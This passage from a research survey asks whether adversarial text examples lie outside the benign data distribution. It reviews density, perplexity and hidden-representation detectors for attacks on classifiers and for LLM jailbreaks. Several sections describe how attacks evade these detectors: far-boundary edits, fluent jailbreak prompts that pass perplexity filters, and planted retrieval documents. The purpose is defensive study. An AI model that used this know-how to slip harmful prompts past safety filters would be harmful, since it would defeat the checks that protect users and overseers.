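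The control is the most useful part of the experiment because it shows that not every word replacement pushes a review off the surface. But it isn't perfectly matched to the attack, since BertAttack targets the words that matter most to the classifier and its replacements need not be synonyms. A tighter control would use the attack's own candidate words in the same positions and keep the versions that didn't change the label.

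Using the surface as a defence also provides indirect evidence. When Nguyen and Luu gave the classifier $\hat t$ in place of $t$, BERT's accuracy under BertAttack on IMDB rose from 1.0% to 33.7%, and RoBERTa's from 0.1% to 51.6%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews did not fall. The improvement seems to depend greatly on how well the surface fits natural text, and not only on random draws confusing the attack's search. With a generator that could produce only one connected surface, and that fitted the sentence vectors less well, BERT's accuracy under attack was 4.3%. Drawing too many candidates made the defence slightly worse, even though it finds closer points. Nguyen and Luu suspect that some of these points come from improbable settings of the generator and are not really on the surface.

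### Density among a classifier's features

Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, use a simpler description of benign text. They run the training texts through the victim model and record the features from its last layer before the output. For each class $k$, such as positive reviews, they calculate the mean $\mu_k$ of these features and their covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. They then treat the class as a multivariate Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. Within a class, the density at a point $z$ depends only on its Mahalanobis distance $d_k$ from the mean:

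$$d_k(z)^2 = (z-\mu_k)^{\top}\Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k), \qquad p_k(z) \propto e^{-d_k(z)^2/2}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point lies from the mean relative to the usual spread in that direction. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a shift of 0.5 from the mean gives an unremarkable distance of 0.5 in the first feature but a distance of 5 in the second.

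With 768 features, the calculation is fragile because some directions have almost no spread in the training data, and dividing by a spread near zero turns tiny errors into very large distances. Yoo and colleagues therefore compress the features to 100 dimensions with kernel PCA, which keeps the combinations that vary most. They then look for the most compact subset containing slightly more than half the texts, and calculate the mean and covariance from that subset alone. This method, called the minimum covariance determinant, stops a few stray texts from distorting the estimate. The fit takes about 25 seconds and uses no adversarial examples.

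They tested this robust density estimate on four attacks. TextFooler and PWWS replace words with synonyms, BAE uses words suggested by BERT, and TF-adjusted is a version of TextFooler that must stay closer to the original meaning. The table gives the AUC when BERT is the model under attack. "Plain Gaussian" means the same method without the two corrections, and the perplexity score comes from the language model GPT-2.

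| Dataset | Attack | Perplexity | Plain Gaussian | Robust density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | TextFooler | 0.769 | 0.945 | 0.977 |
| IMDB | PWWS | 0.717 | 0.924 | 0.952 |
| IMDB | BAE | 0.673 | 0.937 | 0.969 |
| IMDB | TF-adjusted | 0.679 | 0.953 | 0.987 |
| AG-News | TextFooler | 0.910 | 0.935 | 0.969 |
| AG-News | PWWS | 0.895 | 0.920 | 0.954 |
| AG-News | BAE | 0.730 | 0.928 | 0.969 |
| AG-News | TF-adjusted | 0.733 | 0.920 | 0.975 |
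| SST-2 | TextFooler | 0.731 | 0.798 | 0.877 |
| SST-2 | PWWS | 0.734 | 0.784 | 0.866 |
| SST-2 | BAE | 0.670 | 0.768 | 0.810 |

These are strong results for a method trained without adversarial examples, but they are weaker on the short passages of SST-2. With a threshold that falsely flags 10% of benign texts, the method detected 96.6% of TextFooler's output on IMDB but only 66.1% on SST-2.

The most informative comparison is between TextFooler and its stricter version. On IMDB, the stricter limits lowered the AUC of perplexity from 0.769 to 0.679 and that of a rare-word detector from 0.871 to 0.784, while the AUC of robust density, which uses the classifier's features, rose slightly. Making the wording less odd therefore weakened only the scores based on wording. Much of the anomaly seems to lie in how the classifier represents the sentence.

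A toy classifier with one feature suggests why. Suppose negative reviews average $-3$ on this feature and positive ones $+3$, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the predicted label changes at 0. A random synonym might move a negative review from $-3$ to $-2.7$, which is still typical of negative reviews. An attack changes the review until the label flips and then stops, perhaps at 0.1. The classifier now labels the review positive, but only about one positive review in 500 has a value that low. This would explain the high AUCs, and probably the result with random synonyms too. If so, the method depends on attacks stopping soon after the label flips, and Yoo and colleagues did find that its performance fell when attacks continued past the boundary.

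In the toy example, a genuine review with mixed feelings could also be at 0.1, in the gap between the two classes. Low density there would be as much a sign of an ambiguous sentence as of an altered one.

*Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023) extended the comparison to nine attacks and replaced the Gaussian with halfspace-mass depth, which makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. This measure cuts the feature space in two along many random planes and averages, across the cuts, the share of training texts that fall on the same side as the text being tested. An outlier often has few training texts on its side, so its average is lower than that of a text in the middle of the training data. As in the Gaussian method, the comparison is with training texts of the class that the victim model predicts.

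With BERT as the victim model, depth detected adversarial texts with an average AUC of 0.920 across the attacks and three datasets, compared with 0.888 for Mahalanobis distance on the same features and 0.761 for GPT-2's score. The order was the same with RoBERTa. But to catch 90% of the adversarial texts, even the depth measure had to flag 32.1% of benign texts with BERT and 29.0% with RoBERTa. On SST-2, this false-alarm rate ranged from under 10% for the TF-adjusted attack to over 70% for the Pruthi attack. For two of the attacks on IMDB, it varied by more than 30 percentage points depending on which benign texts were in the test. If most adversarial sentences lay well outside the benign distribution, the results would be unlikely to vary this much with the attack and the benign sample.

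### Low confidence is not the same as distance

In *DA3*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) compare original texts with adversarial texts generated by BertAttack, using Mahalanobis distance and the victim model's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any label. The texts come from SST-2 and from MRPC, where the classifier must decide whether two sentences mean the same.

On both SST-2 and MRPC, BERT's confidence was above 0.9 for most original texts and generally lower for adversarial ones. The shift was largest on MRPC, where confidence was below 0.6 for most adversarial texts. Since there are only two labels, confidence can't fall below 0.5, so these texts must lie close to the decision boundary. By contrast, adversarial texts were noticeably further from the training data in Mahalanobis distance on SST-2, but not obviously so on MRPC.

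Wang, Dong and colleagues treat a shift in either distance or confidence as a sign that adversarial texts are out of distribution. This is reasonable for distance but doubtful for confidence, because a classifier can be unsure about an ordinary sentence. The MRPC result is better read as high uncertainty with little anomaly. A confidence of 0.6 corresponds to an entropy of 0.673 nats, close to the maximum of 0.693. This counts against any simple link between anomaly and uncertainty, but it comes from one attack on one dataset, and the entropy of a single model's output cannot distinguish data uncertainty from model uncertainty.

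### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model gives each word $w_i$ a probability based on the words before it, and for a text of $n$ words

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that the text was as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

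Suppose the four words of a short sentence have probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.1. Their product is 0.001, and the perplexity is $0.001^{-1/4} \approx 5.6$. If an attack replaces the last word with one that has a probability of 0.0001, the perplexity rises to 31.6. But in a 40-word review that is otherwise just as predictable, the same replacement raises the perplexity only from 5.6 to 6.7. Ordinary reviews can easily differ by more than that. In practice the increase is often larger, because an odd word makes the next few words harder to predict and attacks on long texts tend to change more words.

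This helps to explain why perplexity did only modestly well in the comparison by Yoo and colleagues, with an AUC between 0.67 and 0.77 on film reviews. The language model used by Arora, Huang and He separated two benign collections, IMDB and SST-2, far better. The two results are only roughly comparable, because that model was tuned on SST-2 and the GPT-2 model used by Yoo and colleagues was not. Still, they suggest that an adversarial review usually differs much less from its original, as text, than one benign collection differs from another.

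Perplexity detects some attacks better than others. Colombo and colleagues found that GPT-2 perplexity outperformed Mahalanobis distance on DeepWordBug's typos and on a word-level attack called IG. They suggest combining different types of scores, which makes sense if typos mainly make the text itself unusual, while well-chosen synonyms mainly produce unusual features in the classifier.

In *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) hide words in a text, have a model such as BERT fill the gaps, and check how the victim model's behaviour changes. Refilling should change an ordinary text little but bring an adversarial one closer to normal language. Detection accuracy reached 98.4% on AG-News, 96.7% on IMDB and 90.1% on SST-2. These figures are less direct evidence of anomaly than those of the density methods, because the final step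 is a classifier that separates normal from adversarial texts.

### Prompts that try to break a model's rules

With large language models, the benign reference becomes a set of acceptable prompts, which can be about anything. A jailbreak also does not have to preserve the meaning of a benign text, since it usually starts from a harmful request and disguises it. It may therefore be unusual because of the disguise or because of its subject.

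Some attacks append a string of characters found by an automated search, and the resulting prompt often reads as gibberish. By 2023, researchers were proposing perplexity filters to catch such prompts. *Detecting Jailbreak Attempts in Clinical Training LLMs Through Automated Linguistic Feature Extraction* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) summarises the evidence as showing that malicious prompts often have anomalous perplexity. Perplexity is much less useful for detecting attacks that are written to be fluent.

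More recent work looks at hidden representations, the vectors that a model computes at each layer as it processes a prompt. The most direct test comes from Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, whose detectors learn only from safe data. One of them, FreqMask-KM, works in four steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild the hidden vector from a few active features, converts the vector into a much longer list of features. For some of the models, about 4,000 numbers become about 16,000 features, of which only around 100 are active for a typical prompt.
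2. A clustering algorithm groups the safe prompts by their features.
3. The method keeps only the features that are most often active on safe prompts.
4. A new prompt's score is its distance from the nearest cluster centre, measured on those features alone.

The grouping matters because safe prompts vary widely. A request for a recipe and a request to fix code may both be ordinary yet lie far apart, so distance from a single average would be a crude measure. Chen and colleagues tested the method on six models and three categories of unsafe behaviour. The table compares its AUC with those of plain Mahalanobis distance and a simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples.

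| Model | Mahalanobis distance | FreqMask-KM | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.756 | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.892 | 0.914 | 0.993 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.913 | 0.937 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.914 | 0.915 | 0.993 |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.843 | 0.900 | 0.990 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.901 | 0.856 | 0.983 |

An AUC of around 0.9, reached without using any unsafe examples, is good evidence that unsafe inputs tend to be unusual for these models. But "unsafe" covers more than altered prompts, and such a detector might be responding to dangerous subjects. The classifier trained on labels also does much better, though its AUC may fall on unfamiliar data, as the AUCs of Fomin's similar classifiers did.

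Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested jailbreaks specifically, using ten attacks on four models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B). Their detector is trained without jailbreaks, but it uses a reference bank of 800 benign prompts and 800 openly malicious ones. At every layer, it ranks the bank by distance from the new prompt and averages the ranks of the ten nearest benign prompts. If the ten closest prompts are all benign, the average is 5.5. If 30 malicious prompts are closer than any benign one, the average is at least 35.5. An outlier detector trained on benign prompts then checks whether the sequence of averages across layers is unusual.

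The detector's mean AUC over the ten attacks was 0.94 on Llama 2 7B. In a test on one of these attacks, it caught 95% of jailbreaks while flagging 5% of ordinary benign prompts. It flagged only 2% of harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as one asking how to make a bomb-shaped cake. This rate was low partly because a quarter of the benign prompts in the reference bank were of this type.

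This is weaker support for the out-of-distribution claim than the AUC suggests, because the ranks compare a prompt's closeness to benign prompts with its closeness to malicious ones. A prompt far from both could still have normal ranks. The trained detector's score has the same weakness.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that jailbreaks look most like malicious prompts in the middle layers and then drift towards the benign ones in the deeper layers. Whether a jailbreak is out of distribution may therefore depend on the layer. The drift also makes sense for an attack, because the model would probably refuse a prompt that still looked malicious in the final layers.

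*Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found a similar in-between position in models that process both images and text. The study used classifiers trained on safe and unsafe inputs, but on no attacks, to estimate at each layer how unsafe an input is. On average, attacks scored above safe inputs but below plainly unsafe ones. By this measure, disguising a harmful request makes it look more normal. An attack on a film review has the opposite effect, making a benign text stranger.

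Other methods learn from labelled examples, so their evidence on the claim is less direct. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) studied eight models from the GPT-J, Llama, Mistral and Mamba families. They compressed the hidden representations of a mixed set of benign and jailbreak prompts into a few factors, then trained a classifier on labelled prompts. The benign and jailbreak prompts formed clearly separate clusters, with similar patterns across the models. Some of these models had no safety training, so the separation can't come only from learned refusals. It could still reflect the subject or style of the prompts.

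*MechAudit-40* (2026) covers 40 ways of attacking a model, from planted instructions to poisoned documents. Its score adds together the output of a classifier trained on attacks and the Mahalanobis distance from benign data, so it does not show how much the distance alone contributes. *TrajGuard* (2026) applies the same distance to four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tracks how it changes as each model writes its answer.

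*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) changes the reference data instead. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe prompt in a safety filter's training data, and calls the prompt out of distribution only if it is far from both. A jailbreak of a familiar type would count as in distribution, even if it looked very different from ordinary prompts. This is a sensible rule for finding new attacks, but Wang and colleagues (2022) meant something different when they called adversarial sentences out of distribution.

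### Whether the two kinds of robustness go together

If adversarial sentences are one kind of out-of-distribution text, a remedy for one problem might also help with the other. Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, using Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mixtral 8x7B. They took adversarial text from two benchmarks, PromptRobust and AdvGLUE++, and out-of-distribution text from product reviews on the Indian retailer Flipkart and medical diagnosis cases in DDXPlus.

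Yang and colleagues tried two remedies that use a language model to clean up the input. In the remedy for adversarial text, the model looks for suspicious words, corrects them and checks its answer. In the remedy for out-of-distribution text, the model rewrites the input in the style of some examples. They rescaled the accuracies on each benchmark to run from 0 to 1, plotted the adversarial results against the out-of-distribution results and fitted a straight line. They report no relation between the two for Llama-2-7B, a negative one for Llama-2-13B and a positive one for Mixtral.

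The negative result comes largely from correcting suspicious words on one benchmark, PromptRobust, where this remedy lowered the accuracy of Llama-2-13B from 77.4% to 58.3%. On the Flipkart reviews, it raised the same model's accuracy from 75.7% to 80.5%. With Mixtral, it raised accuracy on both datasets, from 80.2% to 85.5% on PromptRobust and from 80.7% to 84.7% on Flipkart. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a single benchmark strongly affected their conclusion.

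The method has other weaknesses. Yang and colleagues use "correlation" for the slope of the fitted line, which rests on only three or four versions of each model per benchmark. They also assumed that the Flipkart and DDXPlus texts were out of distribution for all three models, although they suspect that the Flipkart reviews were less out of distribution for Mixtral. Finally, the rescaling exaggerates small differences. Mixtral's accuracies on Flipkart all fall between 80.7% and 85.0%, but after rescaling they span the full range from 0 to 1.

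Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. A remedy could help with both problems only because it makes the model more conservative, or it could fail to transfer because a typo and an unfamiliar medical case are unusual in such different ways. The mixed slopes are therefore very weak evidence either way. The density results of Yoo and colleagues are much better evidence that adversarial sentences are unusual, at least in the features of the model under attack.

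## The case that much adversarial text lies inside the distribution

If density and distance methods work mainly because ordinary attacks stop near the classifier's decision boundary, their AUCs are poor evidence that adversarial sentences are out of distribution. Few training texts lie near the boundary, so a sentence there could get a low density score even if it is ordinary.

### Attacks that continue past the boundary

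Yin and colleagues looked at the gap between the victim model's probabilities for its two most likely labels. A small gap means the text is near the decision boundary. The density method of Yoo and colleagues mostly caught adversarial sentences with small gaps and missed those with large ones, when the sentences came from TextFooler and the Pruthi typo attack.

Yin and colleagues then made the attacks continue. A far-boundary example is an adversarial sentence that the victim model misclassifies with high confidence. To find one, the attack keeps editing until the probability of the wrong label reaches a threshold $\tau$:

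$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad \text{and} \quad p\big(F(X_{\text{adv}}) \mid X_{\text{adv}}\big) \geq \tau.$$

They set $\tau$ at 0.9 for SST-2, AG-News and Yelp restaurant reviews, and at 0.7 for SNLI sentence pairs. With these values, the victim model's average confidence was about the same on far-boundary examples as on natural text.

One of their examples is a fan's boast that the Steelers, an American football team, "still rock with six rings". The ordinary attack changes "rock" to "trembles" and stops when the model picks the wrong label with 57% confidence. The far-boundary attack also changes "still" to "again", which raises that confidence to 95%. Overall, the extra edits did little damage to meaning. People rated how well the meaning survived on a five-point scale, and sentences from SST-2 averaged 3.96 after the ordinary attack and 3.90 after the far-boundary one.

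The detectors did much worse. Against TextFooler, the density method's F1 fell from 72.8% to 45.0% on SST-2 and from 79.2% to 44.6% on Yelp. The F1 of a second detector, which compares a text's distances to its nearest training neighbours in each class, fell to 26.3% on SST-2. Yin and colleagues describe such results as worse than random guessing, which they say has an F1 of 50%.

That comparison is misleading. In a test with equal numbers of benign and adversarial texts, guessing gives an F1 of 50% if the guesser flags half of everything. But Yin and colleagues set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 10% of benign texts. A guesser under the same limit would catch only 10% of the adversarial texts, with a precision of 0.5, so its F1 would be

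$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 + 0.1} \approx 0.17.$$

At that threshold, the density method still caught 31.9% of far-boundary TextFooler examples on SST-2, about three times as many as guessing would. Its AUC fell only from 0.865 to 0.815. In Yin and colleagues' main comparison, which covers two attacks on SST-2 and Yelp, the far-boundary AUC was between 0.726 and 0.852. Across all 16 pairings of four attacks and four datasets, F1 was below 50% in eight, but AUC was never below 0.725.

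Averages over the 16 pairings, with BERT as the victim model, are more representative. Recall is measured at the threshold that flags 10% of benign texts. "Confidence" means using only the victim model's confidence and treating low values as suspicious.

| Score | Recall, ordinary | Recall, far-boundary | AUC, ordinary | AUC, far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 63.6% | 45.2% | 0.870 | 0.829 |
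| Distance to neighbours | 64.1% | 44.6% | 0.856 | 0.809 |
| Confidence | 66.4% | 46.8% | 0.871 | 0.813 |
| Perplexity | 41.3% | 44.0% | 0.771 | 0.785 |

On ordinary attacks, confidence did as well as density on average and had the higher AUC in 11 of the 16 pairings. Yin and colleagues suggest that the density and distance methods may merely approximate the classifier's own probabilities. The AUC results are good evidence that closeness to the boundary could explain much of these methods' success.

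The far-boundary test doesn't remove the problem entirely, though, because confidence still detected far-boundary examples with an average AUC of 0.813. This is probably because the new attacks also stop early, just past 0.9, whereas a classifier like BERT gives many ordinary reviews a probability very close to 1. Two groups can have the same average confidence and still be easy to tell apart. The density method's AUC of 0.829 therefore can't all count as evidence of anomaly. A cleaner test would pair each far-boundary example with a benign text that has the same confidence. The best sign that density adds information beyond confidence comes from SNLI, where its far-boundary AUC was higher for all four attacks, by up to 0.114.

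Perplexity helps answer the boundary argument because GPT-2 computes it without access to the victim model, so it does not depend on closeness to the boundary. Its AUC was higher on far-boundary examples in 13 of the 16 pairings, presumably because the longer search makes more edits. So adversarial sentences are somewhat unusual in their wording, and pushing them further from the boundary tends to make them more unusual. But the effect is weak, since perplexity still missed more than half of the far-boundary examples.

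### Sentences that the trained detector misses

Wang and colleagues' detector uses only the text, so it can't measure closeness to the boundary directly. But it missed some adversarial sentences, and TextFooler was still roughly half as successful when limited to sentences with a low degree of anomaly. Wang and colleagues conclude that the undetectable sentences are the ones that pose a real risk.

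If the detector were ideal, these sentences would be strong evidence that some adversarial text is in distribution. Take a detector trained on equal numbers of benign sentences and of altered ones from a single attack, and suppose that the attack always turns the original $x'$ into the same altered sentence $x$. The altered sentence is then at least as common among the adversarial examples as its original is among the benign ones. A score below 0.5 means that it is more common among the benign examples than among the adversarial ones. Together,

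$$p_{\text{benign}}(x) > p_{\text{adv}}(x) \geq p_{\text{benign}}(x'),$$

so the altered sentence would be more probable as benign text than the sentence it came from. This is quite possible, for example when an attack replaces a rare word with a common one.

A real detector can also miss a sentence because it hasn't learned enough. This probably explains some of the misses on TextFooler, whose word swaps the detector was slow to learn.

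Wang and colleagues try to show that the undetected sentences are natural by plotting 200 of them, all from TextFooler, with 200 benign sentences from SST-2. The undetected sentences closely surround the benign ones. But the positions again come from the detector, so sentences with similar scores should lie close together. The plot includes only adversarial sentences that the detector had classified as benign, so many of them were bound to appear near the benign ones. The same plot would be much more informative with features from a model not trained to detect attacks.

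Some of the sentences that detectors miss may not be adversarial. Yin and colleagues asked crowd workers to label altered reviews and counted how often the workers' label was the opposite of the original. They counted these reversals separately for reviews that their detector had caught and reviews it had missed.

| Dataset and attack | Label changed, caught | Label changed, missed |
|---|---|---|
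| SST-2, TextFooler | 12.9% | 36.0% |
| SST-2, BAE | 13.6% | 59.7% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 21.1% | 41.1% |
| Yelp, BAE | 22.9% | 42.5% |

In one missed example, BAE changed "a bright sheen" to "a bad sheen". The result is an ordinary negative review, and a classifier that labels it negative is right. Sentences like this can't support the view that adversarial text lies inside the distribution. However, people gave the original label to 64% of the missed TextFooler sentences on SST-2 and to about 40% of the missed BAE sentences, so a good number of the missed sentences are real adversarial examples.

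*Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) notes that even small edits can make a text meaningless, ungrammatical or unnatural, and that several published attacks routinely produce such text. It is therefore unclear whether an attacker who changes only words can routinely find valid adversarial sentences. If valid ones are rare, tests on the raw output of attacks may reveal more about clumsy edits than about valid adversarial sentences.

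### Adversarial inputs as ordinary mistakes

Image researchers have studied the same disagreement on data whose distribution they control. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset by randomly shifting, stretching and rotating letters from 1,000 fonts. Because they knew how every image was generated, they knew the exact surface, or manifold, on which the images lie.

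Ordinary adversarial images clearly left this surface. When Stutz and colleagues looked for the closest point on it, they almost always got back the original image, which means that the attack had moved the image away at nearly a right angle. They then searched for adversarial images on the surface itself by changing the settings of the program instead of the pixels. For an image $x$ with the true label $y$, such an on-manifold adversarial example $\tilde x$ must satisfy

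$$f(\tilde x) \neq y \quad \text{and} \quad p(y \mid \tilde x) > p(y' \mid \tilde x) \ \text{ for every other label } y'.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier and $p$ is the true distribution of the data. The classifier must be wrong while the original label is still the most probable one under $p$. Stutz and colleagues found images that meet both conditions, though they were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial images.

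They argue that these images are simply generalisation errors, the mistakes that any imperfect classifier makes on new data. Their evidence is that extra training images lowered both the error on ordinary test images and the success rate of on-manifold attacks, but barely changed the success rate of ordinary attacks. This evidence is quite convincing for the letters, where they knew the surface, but for photographs they had to approximate it with a generative network.

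Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, found that such attacks can be very effective. They tested a classifier trained on ordinary adversarial images made from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It correctly classified 80.7% of unaltered images and 50.2% under an ordinary attack, but only 8.5% under an attack that stayed on the approximate surface. The comparison isn't even, because only the ordinary attack had a limit on how far it could change each pixel.

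In a fairer comparison, Xiao and colleagues gave both attacks the same limit on the size of the change and used a classifier with no special training. Its accuracy fell to 12% when the attack could use only the 500 directions in which the training images vary most, and to 22% with the 500 in which they vary least. An unrestricted attack lowered it further, to 5%.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, defend the older view. They argue that training pulls the decision boundary very close to the surface of natural images, with shallow dents that put each training image on the right side. The shortest way across the boundary therefore leads off the surface. In their experiments, attacks confined to the surface needed much larger changes, which visibly moved the image towards the other class. One attack began to turn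 an aeroplane into a bird by colouring it and shortening its wings. If the image changes enough that people also see a bird, the classifier is no longer wrong, as with the "bad sheen" review.

This geometry doesn't carry over well to text, because words can't shift by tiny amounts as pixels can. Every edit produces another string, which people may or may not be likely to write. Sentence vectors lie in a continuous space, but an attacker who can only edit text is limited to the vectors that actual strings produce.

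The argument about ordinary mistakes does carry over. In tests by Yin and colleagues, BERT mislabelled about 8% of unaltered SST-2 texts, and an attacker can search for more such mistakes. Suppose a sentence has 20 rewordings, all as natural as the original, and the classifier has an independent 5% chance of mislabelling each. The chance that it mislabels at least one is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$. The real chance is probably lower, because a classifier that labels one version correctly will usually label the others correctly too. Still, the attacker needs only one mistake, and all 20 rewordings lie inside the distribution.

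In *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) tried this kind of search on SNLI. They trained one network to generate sentences from vectors and another to find the vector for a given sentence. Their method samples vectors near the original sentence's vector, widening the search until one of the generated sentences changes the classifier's answer.

In one of Zhao and colleagues' sentence pairs, the first sentence describes a man in jean shorts grilling, and the second, "The man is walking his dog", contradicts it. Changing the second sentence to "The person is walking a dog" caused one classifier to label it as following from the first. The new sentence is ordinary and means nearly the same as the old one, so this looks like a valid adversarial sentence inside the distribution. For another classifier, the method produced "A man is winning a race", which is also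 ordinary but has a completely different meaning. The method had some success in finding natural sentences, but being close to the original in its vector space didn't guarantee a similar meaning.

### Which distribution, and which representation

Some fluent adversarial prompts for large language models get past a perplexity filter. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested such a filter on 3,000 records, and it flagged none. However, the records come from only 100 public jailbreak prompts, and the paper studies attacks that it defines partly by their ordinary perplexity. The result shows that fluent attacks are easy to collect, but not what share of real attacks they make up.

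Fluency shows that a text is in-distribution only if the reference distribution is fluent text in general. "Spotless performance by the actor" is fluent English, but film critics seldom phrase it that way, so it may be rare among reviews. Likewise, a well-written request to play a character with no rules may be very unusual among the questions people send to a bank's chatbot.

The choice of benign text can even reverse a result. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) describes attacks that plant misleading documents where a language model will look for information. Perplexity separated planted from benign documents with an AUC of 0.548 on NQ, a collection of general questions, and 0.760 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents. On FiQA, a collection of financial text, the AUC was 0.197 because the planted documents were more fluent than the real ones, with an average perplexity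 of 11.4 against 20.1. But the real documents' perplexity had a standard deviation of 13.9, so 11.4 was not unusual for financial text.

How a method represents a text matters just as much. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* compares attacks with benign prompts deliberately chosen to have similar perplexities. Perplexity therefore performed at about chance, with an AUC between 0.46 and 0.51 across six models. Tracking the entropy of the next-token predictions through the prompt gave an AUC between 0.82 and 0.91. On Llama-2-7B, applying the same tracking to how badly the model predicted each token did even better, with an AUC of 0.918. Perplexity averages this same quantity over the whole prompt, which hid the anomaly.

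Detection also depends on the victim model. In a small test on SST-2, Yin and colleagues replaced BERT with an LSTM, an older type of network. Against TextFooler, the density method's F1 fell from 72.8% to 15.6%, slightly below the 17% expected from guessing at the same false-positive rate, while perplexity's F1 rose from 44.2% to 75.8%. The two tests used different adversarial sentences, because TextFooler chooses its edits for the model it attacks. Still, sentences that look odd to a reader can evidently look normal in a classifier's features, and vice versa.

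The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what "the distribution" means, and less about the evidence. The claim that adversarial sentences lie outside it is most plausible when the distribution is the texts of one task, as represented in the features of a classifier like BERT. The claim that they lie inside it is most plausible when the distribution is fluent English in general and a sentence is judged by a single average over its words.

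## How data uncertainty in text is measured

The other half of Wang and colleagues' suggestion concerns data uncertainty, which researchers estimate with methods that rest on quite different assumptions.

Garbled text is a good way to compare measures of data uncertainty. A sound measure should barely rise for a typo like "blsend", but it should be high if the damage makes the meaning unrecoverable. A measure that rose in both cases would be tracking how unusual the text is, and would make anomaly and data uncertainty look related even if they were not.

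### Disagreement among people

The closest thing to a ground truth comes from asking many people to label the same sentence. If $n_y$ of $n$ people choose label $y$, the entropy of their answers is

$$\hat H(x) = -\sum_y \frac{n_y}{n} \ln \frac{n_y}{n}.$$

If seven of ten readers call a review positive and three call it negative, the entropy of their labels is 0.61 nats, close to the two-label maximum of 0.693.

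Measuring data uncertainty by the entropy of readers' labels takes many labels per sentence. With one label per sentence, the entropy is always zero. If readers in general would split evenly between two labels, three readers will still all agree one time in four, which also gives an entropy of zero. With ten readers, this happens about once in 500 times.

People can also disagree about a label for reasons that have little to do with the wording. In *Hybrid Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Text Classification in Ambiguous Tasks*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2023) note that people define toxicity in conflicting ways. Two readers may both understand a comment and still label it differently. Clearer labelling instructions would remove some of this disagreement, so it counts as data uncertainty only for a given set of instructions.

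Researchers can also ask people directly whether a sentence is ambiguous. In *Trick or Neat*, Karamolegkou, Eberle and colleagues (2025) built a set of 1,529 sentences by altering 40 ambiguous ones. In "The man saw the woman with the telescope", either person could have the telescope. Replacing "telescope" with "binoculars" keeps both readings, while "book" leaves only one plausible. Three people labelled half of the sentences, and their chance-corrected agreement was 91% overall, about 84% when the replacement words were synonyms, and about 98% when they were random or rhyming words.

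One of the rhyming words, "gyroscope", makes the sentence odder but, according to these labels, removes the ambiguity. A single word swap can therefore increase a sentence's anomaly while reducing its data uncertainty.

Most readers would easily correct the misspelling "blsend" and agree on the sentence's label. If a sentence had no recoverable meaning, they would have to guess its label, so they should disagree unless most happened to guess the same way.

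### Noise that a network learns to predict

Kendall and Gal trained networks to estimate the noise in their own predictions. A classifier normally computes a raw score, or logit, for each label, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. In their version, the network predicts a mean $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for each logit:

$$u = \mu(x) + \sigma(x)\,\varepsilon, \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(u).$$

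The noise is "heteroscedastic", which means that its size varies from one input to the next. Training draws $K$ noisy versions of the logits and penalises the network according to the average probability of the observed label $y$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathrm{softmax}\big(u^{(k)}\big)_y.$$

The network learns which inputs are noisy without being told. Suppose a review can be labeled "positive" or "negative", and the logit for "positive" is higher by 4. Without noise, the probability of "positive" is 0.98. If the gap between the logits has noise with a standard deviation of 4, the average probability falls to about 0.82. The penalty then rises from 0.02 to 0.20 when the review is positive, but falls from 4.02 to 1.71 when it is negative. The noise therefore lowers the average penalty if more than about 7% of such reviews are negative.

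However, a gap of about 1.5 with no noise also gives a probability of 0.82. The penalty depends only on the average probabilities, so the network cannot learn from the labels which of the two solutions is right. The entropy of the average prediction is therefore a safer measure than the size of the noise.

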